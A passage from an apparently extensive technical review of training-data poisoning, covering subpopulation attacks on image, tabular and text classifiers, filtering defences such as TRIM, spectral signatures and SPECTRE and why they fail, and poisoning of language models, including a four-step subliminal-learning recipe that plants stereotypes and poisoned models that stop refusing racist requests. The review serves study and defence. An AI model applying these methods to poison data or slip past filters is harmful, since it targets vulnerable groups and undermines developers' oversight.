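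Attacks on inputs known in advance also work better when the inputs come from one cluster. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching against sets of 30 CIFAR-10 test images, with 500 poison images per attack. On average, the attacks succeeded on 7.2% of the images when the 30 were chosen at random from one class, and on 13.4% when they came from a single cluster. The best attack on a cluster got 95% of its targets misclassified, compared with 30% for the best attack on a random set. Similar images need similar changes to the model, so one set of poison images can work against many of them.

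### Groups defined by race, sex and age

ClusterMatch usually does more damage than FeatureMatch, but an attacker who wants to harm particular people will care more about who they are than about how easy they are to attack. On UCI Adult, Jagielski and colleagues attacked groups defined by education, race and gender. At $\rho=2$, the model's accuracy on Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

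On UTKFace, the easiest group to attack was people over 60 in the dataset's category for Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy on this group fell by 40 points, from 100% to 60%, compared with 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The model predicts gender from only the pixels of each photograph, so it must have learned to recognize features that go with age and race, even though it was not trained to predict either.

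The figures are uncertain because the groups are small. The drop for the group over 60 is exactly 40 points at all three poisoning ratios, which suggests the test set has very few such people. On UCI Adult, the researchers kept only groups of 10 to 100 people. Damage to the worst-hit group was 47 points at $\rho=1$ but 25 at $\rho=2$. They attribute such reversals to the irregular loss surface of neural networks, though noise from small samples may also contribute.

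Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found similar effects in medical images. They trained a network on about 18,500 chest X-rays to detect signs of pneumonia. They changed between 5% and 100% of the pneumonia labels in the training data to "no finding" for one group of patients at a time. The network then missed more pneumonia in the attacked group. To compare groups, the researchers measured how quickly each group's miss rate rose relative to the overall miss rate as the share of false labels grew. This measure was 3.85 for patients under 20 and 0.94 for patients aged 40 to 60.

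The damage often spread to similar patients. An attack on those aged 60 to 80 had a score of 2.54 for that group and 1.74 for patients aged 40 to 60. False labels for girls and women under 20 mainly harmed boys and men of the same age instead. The bias also carried over to two other collections of X-rays, where the scores for patients aged 60 to 80 were 2.45 and 2.41, almost as high as on the original data.

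Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these attacks leave overall performance intact. That is plausible when the target is a small age group, but they also targeted all women and all men. Women are a large share of the patients, so if the model misses many more cases among them, the overall miss rate must also rise unless the model detects more cases among men.

Efforts to help small groups could also help the attacker. Some training methods give more weight to examples on which a model has low confidence, on the assumption that they belong to neglected groups. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the model has even lower confidence on the poison than on any real group. These methods may therefore give the poison extra weight.

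### Why some groups need more poison

Mislabelling is a fairly weak attack, so a group that survives it may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, used stronger attacks to study what makes a group vulnerable. They trained linear support vector machines and measured *difficulty*, the smallest number of poison points that made the model misclassify half of the group, divided by the size of the whole clean training set ($\rho$ divides by the size of the group instead).

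Their main method begins with a *target model* that already makes the mistakes the attacker wants. The attacker adds poison points one at a time and retrains the model after each. Each new point is the one where the current model's loss most exceeds the target model's. This pulls the developer's model towards the target model. The attacker needs the clean training data for this, which Jagielski and colleagues' attacker doesn't have.

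Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 datasets with two features each, so they could plot the results. They varied how far apart the two classes were and how many labels were random, then attacked 12,317 clusters. Where the classes overlapped or the labels were noisy, nearly every cluster was easy to attack. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, the hardest of the four clusters they illustrate took 70 poison points, equal to 3.5% of the dataset. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the poison needed ranged from about 5% to 36%.

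If that dataset also has 2,000 points, 36% is about 700 poison points, and the cluster, one of 16, probably has around 125 members, so $\rho$ is nearly 6. The impossibility theorem for local learners requires only $\rho=1$, but it doesn't apply to linear classifiers, which aren't local.

A group's location within its class explains much of the difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an earlier interactive article by the same team, shows this with animations. A group at the edge of its class is easy to attack because a slight tilt of the boundary separates it from the rest of the class. A group in the middle has clean points on all sides that hold the boundary in place, and attacking one such group took more than 800 poison points.

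To measure this in data with many features, Rose and colleagues used the *loss difference*, the additional loss on clean data that the attacker has to impose. Write $L(w;S)$ for the total loss of parameters $w$ on a set $S$, $w_c$ for the clean model and $w_t$ for the target model. Leaving regularization aside, training prefers $w_t$ to $w_c$ on the poisoned data only if

$$L(w_c;D_p)-L(w_t;D_p)\;\ge\;L(w_t;D)-L(w_c;D).$$

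The right-hand side is the loss difference. If no poison point can add more than $G$ to the left-hand side, the number of poison points must be at least the loss difference divided by $G$. For example, if the target model adds 300 to the loss on the clean data and each poison point can offset at most 3, the attacker needs at least 100 points.

The loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty, both on the synthetic data and on UCI Adult. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on it did not. Part of the correlation is built in, because the attack steers the model towards the same target models that define the loss difference. The results for the other measures still show that a developer can't assume a group is safe just because the model classifies it perfectly.

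On UCI Adult, Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups of people with incomes of $50,000 or less, defined by up to three attributes. Two groups of women in clerical jobs show how unpredictable the results are. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. They differed only in family status, which the dataset lists as "unmarried" for one and "not in family" for the other. Difficulty was 0.02 (roughly 300 poison points) for the unmarried group and 0.07 (roughly 1,100) for the other.

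The number of high earners who share a group's attributes partly explains how hard the group is to attack. The more there are, the less clean data the attacker has to overcome. Among groups that made up 1% to 2% of the training data and that the model classified perfectly, attacks tended to get easier as the share of high earners rose. But difficulty varied widely even among groups with nearly the same share.

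### Larger models

A more flexible model can give wrong answers for one group without changing its answers for others. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with artificial two-dimensional data. Poison in one cluster hardly moved the boundary of a logistic regression, because clean clusters nearby held it in place, but the boundary of a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent around the poisoned cluster.

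They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on real data. On UCI Adult, they compared logistic regression with neural networks of different sizes. On CivilComments, with 269,037 training comments, they used four versions of BERT to detect toxic comments. On CelebA, with 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, they used three ResNets to predict gender. Their attacker changes existing training labels and doesn't add examples. At $\rho=1$, half of a group's labels are wrong, and at $\rho=2$, two-thirds are.

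At $\rho=1$, average target damage was 82% higher in relative terms for the largest model than for the smallest on UCI Adult, 27% higher on CivilComments and no higher on CelebA. At $\rho=2$, it was 89%, 45% and 22% higher, respectively. This fits the results of Jagielski and colleagues, who found that damage was greater for larger or more fully retrained models on all three datasets where they compared them.

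The averages hide big differences between groups. For one CivilComments group, the 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, target damage at $\rho=2$ was 2 points for BERT Tiny, the smallest model, and 82 for BERT Medium. In the largest groups, damage differed by only about 2 points between models, because there was enough poison to shift even the small models. Damage to the smallest groups was low in every model, averaging 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

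Gupta and colleagues infer that attacks on small annotated groups aren't feasible. Jagielski and colleagues did heavily damage clusters of fewer than 200 examples, but those clusters made up about 0.5% to 1% of their training sets, and the attacker chose them because the network already grouped their members together. The smallest CivilComments groups have a few dozen members each, less than 0.02% of the comments, and their members share only an annotation. Gupta and colleagues suspect that an attack's success also depends on how easily the model can recognize the group. A model trained on UCI Adult receives race and gender as inputs, while a network trained on CelebA has to infer age and hair colour from photographs.

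Their results also don't contradict the finding of Rose and colleagues that a group's size doesn't predict how hard it is to attack. If two groups need the same number of poison points and one is ten times smaller, the smaller one needs a poisoning ratio ten times higher. Small groups will therefore resist the attack in an experiment that fixes $\rho$ at 2. An attacker who can add any number of examples isn't bound by that limit, and a few hundred extra comments would still be a tiny part of CivilComments.

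It is less certain that size itself makes models vulnerable. The larger versions of BERT are also better at understanding text, so they may be better at telling which comments belong to the group. Gupta and colleagues don't report collateral damage, which would help show whether the harm is more tightly confined to the group in larger models. The largest network in any of these experiments has 134 million parameters, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in language models thousands of times larger.

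## Tests of robust-estimation defences against localized attacks

In the experiments on subpopulations, the developer trained on all the data received, but a developer can also filter it first. Sever's theorem gives no guarantee for a single cluster of faces or film reviews, but its filter might still catch mislabelled examples because they are often outliers. Jagielski and colleagues tested Sever and three other filters against their attacks.

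### Trimmed-loss training

The simplest of these filters is TRIM, which its inventors designed for linear regression. It starts with $n$ training examples, poison included, and a number $m$ of examples to discard:

1. Fit the model to the current training set, which at first is all $n$ examples.
2. Compute the fitted model's loss on all $n$ examples, including any discarded earlier.
3. Keep the $n-m$ examples with the lowest loss and refit.
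4. Stop when the selection no longer changes.

A real developer has to guess $m$. Jagielski and colleagues set it to the exact number of poison points for both Sever and TRIM, to show the defences at their best. They allowed at most five rounds.

The table gives target damage in percentage points on UTKFace, for a VGG-16 with only the last layer retrained. The clusters are among those that the attack damaged most when there was no defence.

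| Attacked cluster | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, ρ = 2 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second, ρ = 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third, ρ = 2 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth, ρ = 2 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| Average of four, ρ = 2 | 33 | 12 | 18 |
| Average of four, ρ = 1 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Average of four, ρ = 0.5 | 13 | 2 | 5 |

Both defences helped on average. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, since clusters picked for heavy damage in one training run tend to look less damaged in the next, even without a defence. Each cluster also has only around 40 test images, so the difference between 24 and 26 points is about one image.

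TRIM removed all the damage in one cluster and none in another, and a developer who doesn't know which cluster is under attack can't tell which result they got. On film reviews at $\rho=2$, TRIM didn't reduce the damage for a BERT model with only its last layers retrained, and reduced it by about 8% for a fully retrained one.

### When the clean points look like outliers

Jagielski and colleagues use a logistic regression on three clusters of 20 points each to illustrate one way TRIM can fail. The attacker adds 30 mislabelled points to one cluster, and the model starts to favour the wrong class there. TRIM then discards clean points instead of poison, which makes the model worse.

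A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can set its prediction for the attacked cluster independently of the others. Logistic regression then gives the wrong label a probability equal to its share of the labels in the cluster, which is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of its label, so it is

$$-\ln 0.6\approx0.51\ \text{ for poison},\qquad -\ln 0.4\approx0.92\ \text{ for clean points}.$$

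With $m=30$, TRIM first discards all 20 clean points in the cluster. If the model fits the other clusters well, the other ten points it discards are poison, which leaves 20 poison points and no clean ones in the cluster. The refitted model assigns high probability to the wrong label there, so the clean points have a very high loss and TRIM never restores them to the training set.

Sever fails on the same example for a similar reason. The gradient of the logistic loss is the input multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label. This gap is 0.6 for clean points and 0.4 for poison points, with opposite signs. The average gradient in the cluster is zero because $20\times0.6=30\times0.4$, so each point's score is proportional to its squared gap, which is 0.36 for clean points and 0.16 for poison points.

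In this simplified model, clean points have the higher loss whenever $\rho$ is above 1. The results on faces don't follow that rule closely. At $\rho=2$, poison outnumbered clean examples two to one in all four clusters, yet TRIM removed most of the damage in two. VGG-16 shares parameters across clusters, so clean faces elsewhere can keep its predictions close to the correct labels, which gives the poison the higher loss.

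TRIM can also fail when the poison is in the minority. At $\rho=0.5$, the attack caused 12 points of damage in one cluster with or without TRIM, and 13 with Sever. This may be because many clean faces also have high loss. The clean model misclassifies about 15% of test images, and a similar error rate on the training set would mean about 1,000 misclassified clean images. TRIM could discard only about 24 examples, so it would miss any poison whose loss was not among the very highest.

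### Filters built to catch triggers

Ideas from robust statistics have worked better against triggers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) apply a score like Sever's to a network's representations instead of its gradients. They train a network on the poisoned data and, for each label, find the direction along which the representations of its examples vary most. They score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, remove the highest-scoring examples from every class, and retrain from scratch. The developer has to supply an upper bound on the number of poison examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each class.

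This relies on the network learning to represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger is such a good predictor of the attacker's label. Let $q$ be the poison's share of the examples in the attacked class, and suppose that clean and poisoned representations each have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates them, apart from a fraction less than $q$ of each, if their averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

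$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{q}.$$

At $q=5\%$ the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart, and at 1% about $24\sigma$.

In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues report eight attacks, each run with 250 poison images and again with 500. Before filtering, the triggers worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images. Filtering left 0 to 57 poison images in the runs with 250, and at most 7 in the runs with 500. After retraining, the networks gave triggered images the attacker's label at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a clean network did. Tran and colleagues also tried methods from robust stochastic optimization, the family that includes Sever, and found that these did not reliably detect the poison.

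This filter can miss poison because the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with it. Suppose clean representations have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and 2.5% of the class is poison, shifted by 10 units along the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to only about 3.4, so the filter still uses the first direction and misses the poison.

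*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by rescaling the representations so that clean data have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 3.4, and the poison stands out. However, the developer has to estimate the clean variances from poisoned data. The ordinary estimate in the second direction would be 3.4, and dividing by it would hide the poison again. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, after reducing the representations to fewer dimensions. It then gives high scores to examples that lie far out along the directions with the most variance after rescaling.

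The table shows how often a one-pixel trigger worked on CIFAR-10 after each defence.

| Poison images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |

*Activation clustering* splits the representations of each class into two groups and treats one of them, usually the smaller, as poison. With 125 poison images, the trigger worked more often under either of the older defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, than with no defence. Hayase and colleagues attribute the result for spectral signatures to the defence removing clean images.

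Across 15 attacks with pixel or periodic triggers, no trigger worked more than 0.4% of the time after SPECTRE filtered the training data. The robust covariance estimate was essential to the filtering. In a one-pixel attack with 125 poison images, SPECTRE removed 124 of them. It removed 51 when Hayase and colleagues used the ordinary covariance instead, and none when they skipped the rescaling.

### The same filters on subpopulations

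Jagielski and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures as defences against label flipping, using the worst-hit cluster for each of two models. The UTKFace model was a VGG-16 with its last layer retrained, attacked at $\rho=1$. The IMDB model was a fully retrained BERT, attacked at $\rho=2$.

| Data | Defence | Poison found | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
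|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| UTKFace | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| IMDB | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDB | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

On UTKFace, activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poison images, but it discarded about 1,800 images to do so. A model trained on the remaining images did almost as badly on the targeted cluster as one trained with the poison. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the loss of so much training data. On film reviews, spectral signatures found less of the poison than a random 15% of the data would have contained.

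Each poisoned example in these attacks is an ordinary face or review with a wrong label, so it has no trigger for the network to pick out. In the UTKFace model, only the last layer is trained, so the representations also can't change to make the poison stand out.

Removing clean data can itself harm small groups. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) warns that discarding examples can do the most harm to rare classes, and that its filter may flag these classes as anomalous because they have so little training data.

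### Later tests on triggers

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two older filters, both depend on the poison being a minority of its class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a small network on each version. All the poison carried the same label, so at the 10% rate it made up half of that class.

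Activation clustering found 92% of the poison at the lowest poisoning rate, 96% at the middle rate and none at the highest, where the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang had set the method to flag a group only if it made up at most 35% of its class, which probably explains why it found no poison at the highest rate.

For spectral signatures, Tamang reports the probability that a random poison image scores higher than a random clean one. As the poisoning rate rose, this probability fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and then to 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the decline occurs because Tamang ranks images within each class, which would limit even a perfect filter to about 0.85 at the middle rate and 0.78 at the highest rate, 10%. The 0.545 measured at 10% is still well below that limit.

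Tamang does not explain this, but the geometry suggests a reason. Let $q$ be the poisoned fraction of the class. If the clean and poisoned averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart, they lie $q\Delta$ and $(1-q)\Delta$ from the average of the whole class. At $q=1/2$ these distances are equal, so the two groups get similar scores however far apart they are. On a chest X-ray dataset, the same 10% poisoning rate made only 28% of the affected class poisoned, and activation clustering found over 99% of the poisoned examples.

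The best settings also vary with the attack. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested models of source code and found that the usual configuration was not the best in more than two-thirds of attack scenarios. Scoring along more than ten directions worked better at low poisoning rates, and three or fewer at high rates, but a developer normally doesn't know the rate. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) adds that a trigger in code may not leave its signal along a single direction.

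SPECTRE's near-perfect results did not carry over to every setting. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on dataset distillation, in which a developer compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean data in some cases on photographs of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers applied it only to the attacked class.

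### Removing one attack and bounding every attack

The theorem of Tran and colleagues shows that the spectral-signature filter finds poison whose representations lie far from the clean ones. Unlike Sever's theorem, it doesn't bound the harm from poison that the filter misses. In the experiments of Hayase and colleagues, spectral signatures failed to remove 125 poisoned images, which were enough to make the trigger work 83% of the time.

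The theorem behind SPECTRE concerns the accuracy of the estimated mean and covariance, and doesn't limit how often a trigger works. It also assumes that clean representations are Gaussian and requires on the order of $d^2/q^2$ examples. With the 4,096 dimensions of the paper's network, $d^2$ alone is about 17 million, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images. Even after a reduction to 60 dimensions, the formula gives more than a million examples at $q=5\%$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

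*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that a defence using SPECTRE prevents a model from learning a backdoor, but only in a simplified setting. The defence also trains a second model on the filtered data and stops its training early.

The impossibility theorem of Jagielski and colleagues limits what any such proof could show about subpopulation attacks. If a filter evaluates each subpopulation using only that subpopulation's examples, the filter and the local model it protects together form a local learner, so the theorem applies to them.

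## Experiments on language models and evidence from deployed systems

The models in the earlier experiments sort inputs into classes, so each prediction is either right or wrong. A chatbot writes text, and an attacker may want it to do something other than make an error, such as mention a particular country in every poem or show contempt for people who write in a certain dialect.

### Benchmark averages in place of average error

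A large language model learns in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text by lowering its average loss over all tokens. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training it on a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage.

Developers usually judge the finished model by its accuracy on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge of school science questions, and HellaSwag of short passages with several possible continuations. These scores take the place of aggregate error and can hide local harm in the same way, but target damage counts in proportion to $q$, the attacked group's share of the benchmark questions, instead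 of its share $p$ of the population. For example, even if a tenth of a chatbot's users want poems, none of these three benchmarks includes a request for one, so $q$ is zero for an attack on poems and the scores can reflect only collateral damage.

### Ten poisoned poems

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 freely available models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. In their main experiments, each poisoned example paired a request for a poem with a response of about 500 words that mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as "1997" or "Guatemala". The requests contained no trigger, so this was a subpopulation attack on all requests for poems. The attack succeeded whenever a new poem contained the chosen content.

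The average success rate was 38.8% across all models and 16 versions of the attack. With the version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models had success rates above 70%, and the highest was 91.5%. The attacker's content appeared in only about 0.5% of responses to other tasks. Putting five mentions in each poisoned response instead of one roughly doubled the success rate.

The models also learned more than the exact words in the poison. In one version, the ten poisoned poems contained seven different years between them. The fine-tuned models learned to put years in poems generally, and used an average of 39 different ones.

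To measure collateral damage, Sun and colleagues ran the three benchmarks on all 12 models before fine-tuning and again after an attack that inserted "1997" five times into each poisoned response. This attack worked on 64.5% of poems on average. Across the 36 pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy rose or fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point, for a net average rise of about 0.1 points. The largest change was an improvement of 3.4 points.

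The baseline is each model before any fine-tuning, so this comparison measures the combined effect of the poison and the 1,000 clean examples. A small gain from the clean data could offset a small loss from the poison. Still, these scores alone would give no reason to suspect an attack.

The 1% budget makes the attack look harder than it was. The clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so the poison was the only fine-tuning data for the attacked task, and the poisoning ratio $\rho$ would have a zero in its denominator. The models had seen ordinary poems only in pretraining. A developer whose fine-tuning data include a few hundred clean poems might be much safer.

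Tasks that left the model less freedom were harder to attack. The average success rate fell to 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary into a story, and to 12.3% when it had to write a story around given facts. For poems, with a single mention per poisoned response, the rate fell from 34% at 100 words to 11% at 1,000 words.

The training method made an even bigger difference. Sun and colleagues mostly used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. When they retrained all the parameters of three models instead, the average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. Jagielski and colleagues found the opposite for VGG-16 and BERT, where retraining more layers usually made the damage worse.

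Sun and colleagues suggest that retraining all of a model's parameters dilutes the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full retraining, so each training step changed the parameters less. This is common practice, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether full retraining or the lower learning rate protected the models.

### Why the robustness theorems don't cover these models

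A robust-estimation theorem applies to a particular learning procedure. Sun and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, which follows the average gradient and does nothing to limit the influence of bad examples.

Replacing it with a robust procedure would not be enough to obtain a useful guarantee. For a model with eight billion parameters, LoRA at the setting they used trains at least 50 million added parameters. In the worst-case formula of Gao and colleagues, the statistical error is larger than the corruption term by a factor of

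$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\varepsilon n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000{,}000}{10}}\approx2{,}200,$$

because $\varepsilon n$ is just the number of poisoned examples. The bound on excess risk would therefore be far too loose to be useful, even if the loss were convex. It isn't, so Sever's theorem could at most guarantee a nearly flat spot on the loss surface.

Pretraining uses far more data, so the dimension is less of an obstacle. But the loss is still not convex, and a developer would have to compute a gradient with billions of entries for each document and compare these gradients.

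A guarantee for average loss would also not cover the harm in this attack. The clean fine-tuning examples include no requests for poems, so average loss over the population they represent gives poems no weight. A guarantee about a particular answer requires a different kind of proof, such as a certificate for that one output.

### A dialect as the target

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) targeted speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They paired AAVE prompts with toxic responses based on ten racial stereotypes, then mixed these pairs into a public dataset of instructions and responses. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2.

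The test prompts came in pairs, one in AAVE and one with the same meaning in Standard American English (SAE). Because the two prompts differ only in dialect, the pairs are a demanding test of whether the harm stays local. The table gives the toxicity of the responses as scored by Detoxify, an automatic classifier.

| Clean examples | Poison examples | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, SAE | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, SAE |
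|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 3,800 | 4 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 3,960 | 40 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 3,996 | 200 (about 5%) | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

With about 5% poison, the 3B model became much more toxic in response to AAVE and only slightly more toxic in response to SAE. The effect was less confined to AAVE in the smaller model, whose score for SAE rose by 11 points, about half as much as its score for AAVE.

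The other rows make it hard to draw finer conclusions. With the same 200 poison examples and almost four times as much clean data, toxicity on AAVE nearly tripled for the 1B model but fell below the unpoisoned level for the 3B model. Abbas and colleagues suggest that interactions between factors such as model size and context length may explain the irregular pattern. Variation between training runs could also explain it, but the results don't include a measure of that variation. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, yet the 3B model had the higher score for AAVE in only three of the six poisoned settings.

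They also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, check responses for stereotypes, because a response can be demeaning without any toxic words. With 5% poison, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 72% of the 3B model's responses to AAVE. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it flagged 34% of responses after 4 poison examples and 42% after 200. The results for Qwen don't include an unpoisoned model, so GPT-4o might have flagged a third of its responses without any poison.

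Abbas and colleagues report no general benchmark scores, so their study doesn't show whether average performance held steady. There is some evidence of wider harm. The clean Llama models refused adversarial requests for racist text, but the poisoned ones complied, often at the first attempt, and used slurs that were not in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on toxic responses seems to have weakened the models' general safety training as well as changing how they respond to one dialect.

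### Poison that never mentions its target

A developer could catch the poison in the dialect study by reading it. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, made poison that looks harmless. They relied on *subliminal learning*, an effect in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even when that output has nothing to do with the trait. The attack has four steps:

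1. Fine-tune a "teacher" model on about 6,000 examples of dangerous advice about extreme sports, which makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.
2. Give it a one-sentence stereotype as a standing instruction, for example that poor people are lazy, and have it respond to ordinary creative-writing prompts.
3. Discard every text that mentions the target group, even indirectly.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining texts, up to 3,700 of them.

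The idea behind it resembles gradient matching. Giving a model the stereotype as an instruction makes some stories slightly more probable than others, even stories about zombies or teenage romance. Training on each of these stories moves the student slightly towards the instructed model's behaviour, and thousands of small changes in the same direction add up.

Cho and colleagues asked student models based on Llama 3.1 8B open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The share of biased answers rose from about 20% to 47% for the stereotype about Muslims, to 70% for the one about Black people and to 80% for the one about poor people.

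A multiple-choice test called BBQ, which can be scored without a judge, gave a similar result. The questions give too little information for an answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". The bias score is the number of answers that fit the stereotype minus the number that go against it, per hundred questions. For questions about Muslims, the score rose from 2 to 49. The reported scores for this group are all multiples of 1/82, so this part of the test probably has only 82 questions. Chance could move the score by several points, but not by 47.

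The harm was fairly confined to the targeted group for some stereotypes and less so for others. Halfway through training, the score had risen by 32 points for Muslims, while the average for other religious groups had fallen by 3. The stereotype about male leaders raised the score by 16 points for men and by 8 for other gender groups.

It is less clear that benchmark scores stayed intact. Cho and colleagues report changes of between −0.12 and +0.05, labelled as percentage points, on ARC, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming). But GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so one answer changes the score by nearly 0.08 points, and a single run could not produce a change of 0.03 or 0.05. If the figures are instead fractions, the Llama student lost 12 points on ARC and 9 on GSM8K, which a developer would notice.

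The experiment also differs from the contamination model because the attacker supplied the entire fine-tuning set, so an outlier filter has no clean majority to compare the poison with. Cho and colleagues instead measured how much more probable each dataset's texts became when they gave a model the suspected stereotype as an instruction. They compared this increase with the increases for 20 harmless sentences of the same form. The test flagged 15 of 24 poisoned datasets and none of 12 clean ones, but the developer has to guess the stereotype and use the same model that wrote the data.

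The attack depended on the match between teacher and student. Data from a Llama teacher had a much weaker effect on a Mistral student than data from a Mistral teacher, and on average reduced bias in an OLMo student. Mathematical texts did not transmit the stereotypes. In a student with 32 billion parameters, the score for Muslims rose by 23 points with Llama's data, but no other score rose by more than 4.

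### Medical misinformation

Many language models get their medical knowledge from unchecked web text. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on such text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they replaced or supplemented 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

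Another review, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, specifies that the 0.001% refers to training tokens, which would be ten million tokens in a dataset of a trillion. Whether the share or the absolute amount matters for large models is a separate question. The share is a thousand times smaller than in the attack on poems. The effect is also much smaller, though the first review doesn't make clear whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

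Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Because it works on the output, it doesn't require finding the poison in the training data.

### Evidence from deployed systems

These researchers all poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Their work shows that localized attacks on language models can succeed, but it doesn't document an attack on a system in public use or indicate how often real attackers attempt one.

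Some demonstrations come closer to real use. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an altered version of the open model GPT-J that gave false information about chosen subjects. Its creators put it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to show how someone might unknowingly download a compromised model. They had edited the model's parameters directly, so PoisonGPT isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned training data. Geiping and colleagues did poison training data, uploading a poisoned ImageNet to Google's commercial service, but this was also a test by researchers.

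To establish a real case of poisoning, an investigator would need to find the planted text, show that the developer trained on it and show that a model trained without it behaves differently. A chatbot's false or biased answer isn't enough, because the model could have learned the same thing from ordinary web pages or found it in a search while answering. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data, let alone retrain the model without the planted text.

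According to the review of cybersecurity in health systems, staff can mistake the effects of poisoned training data for an attack on the running system. If benchmark scores also look normal, staff have little reason to examine the training data. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

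## Measuring the sensitivity of one prediction or subpopulation

Tools from robust statistics can measure how easily poison could change one particular prediction, even when a model's benchmark scores look normal. These measures of sensitivity apply to any number computed from data. Statisticians usually study a parameter or an average, but the number can also be the prediction at one input or the average loss on one subpopulation.

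### Three measures

Let $T(P)$ be the number that interests the developer when the data follow the distribution $P$, for example the prediction at $x_0$ of a model trained on $P$. Frank Hampel's *influence function* measures how $T$ changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a single point $z$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\,\delta_z\big)-T(P)}{\varepsilon}.$$

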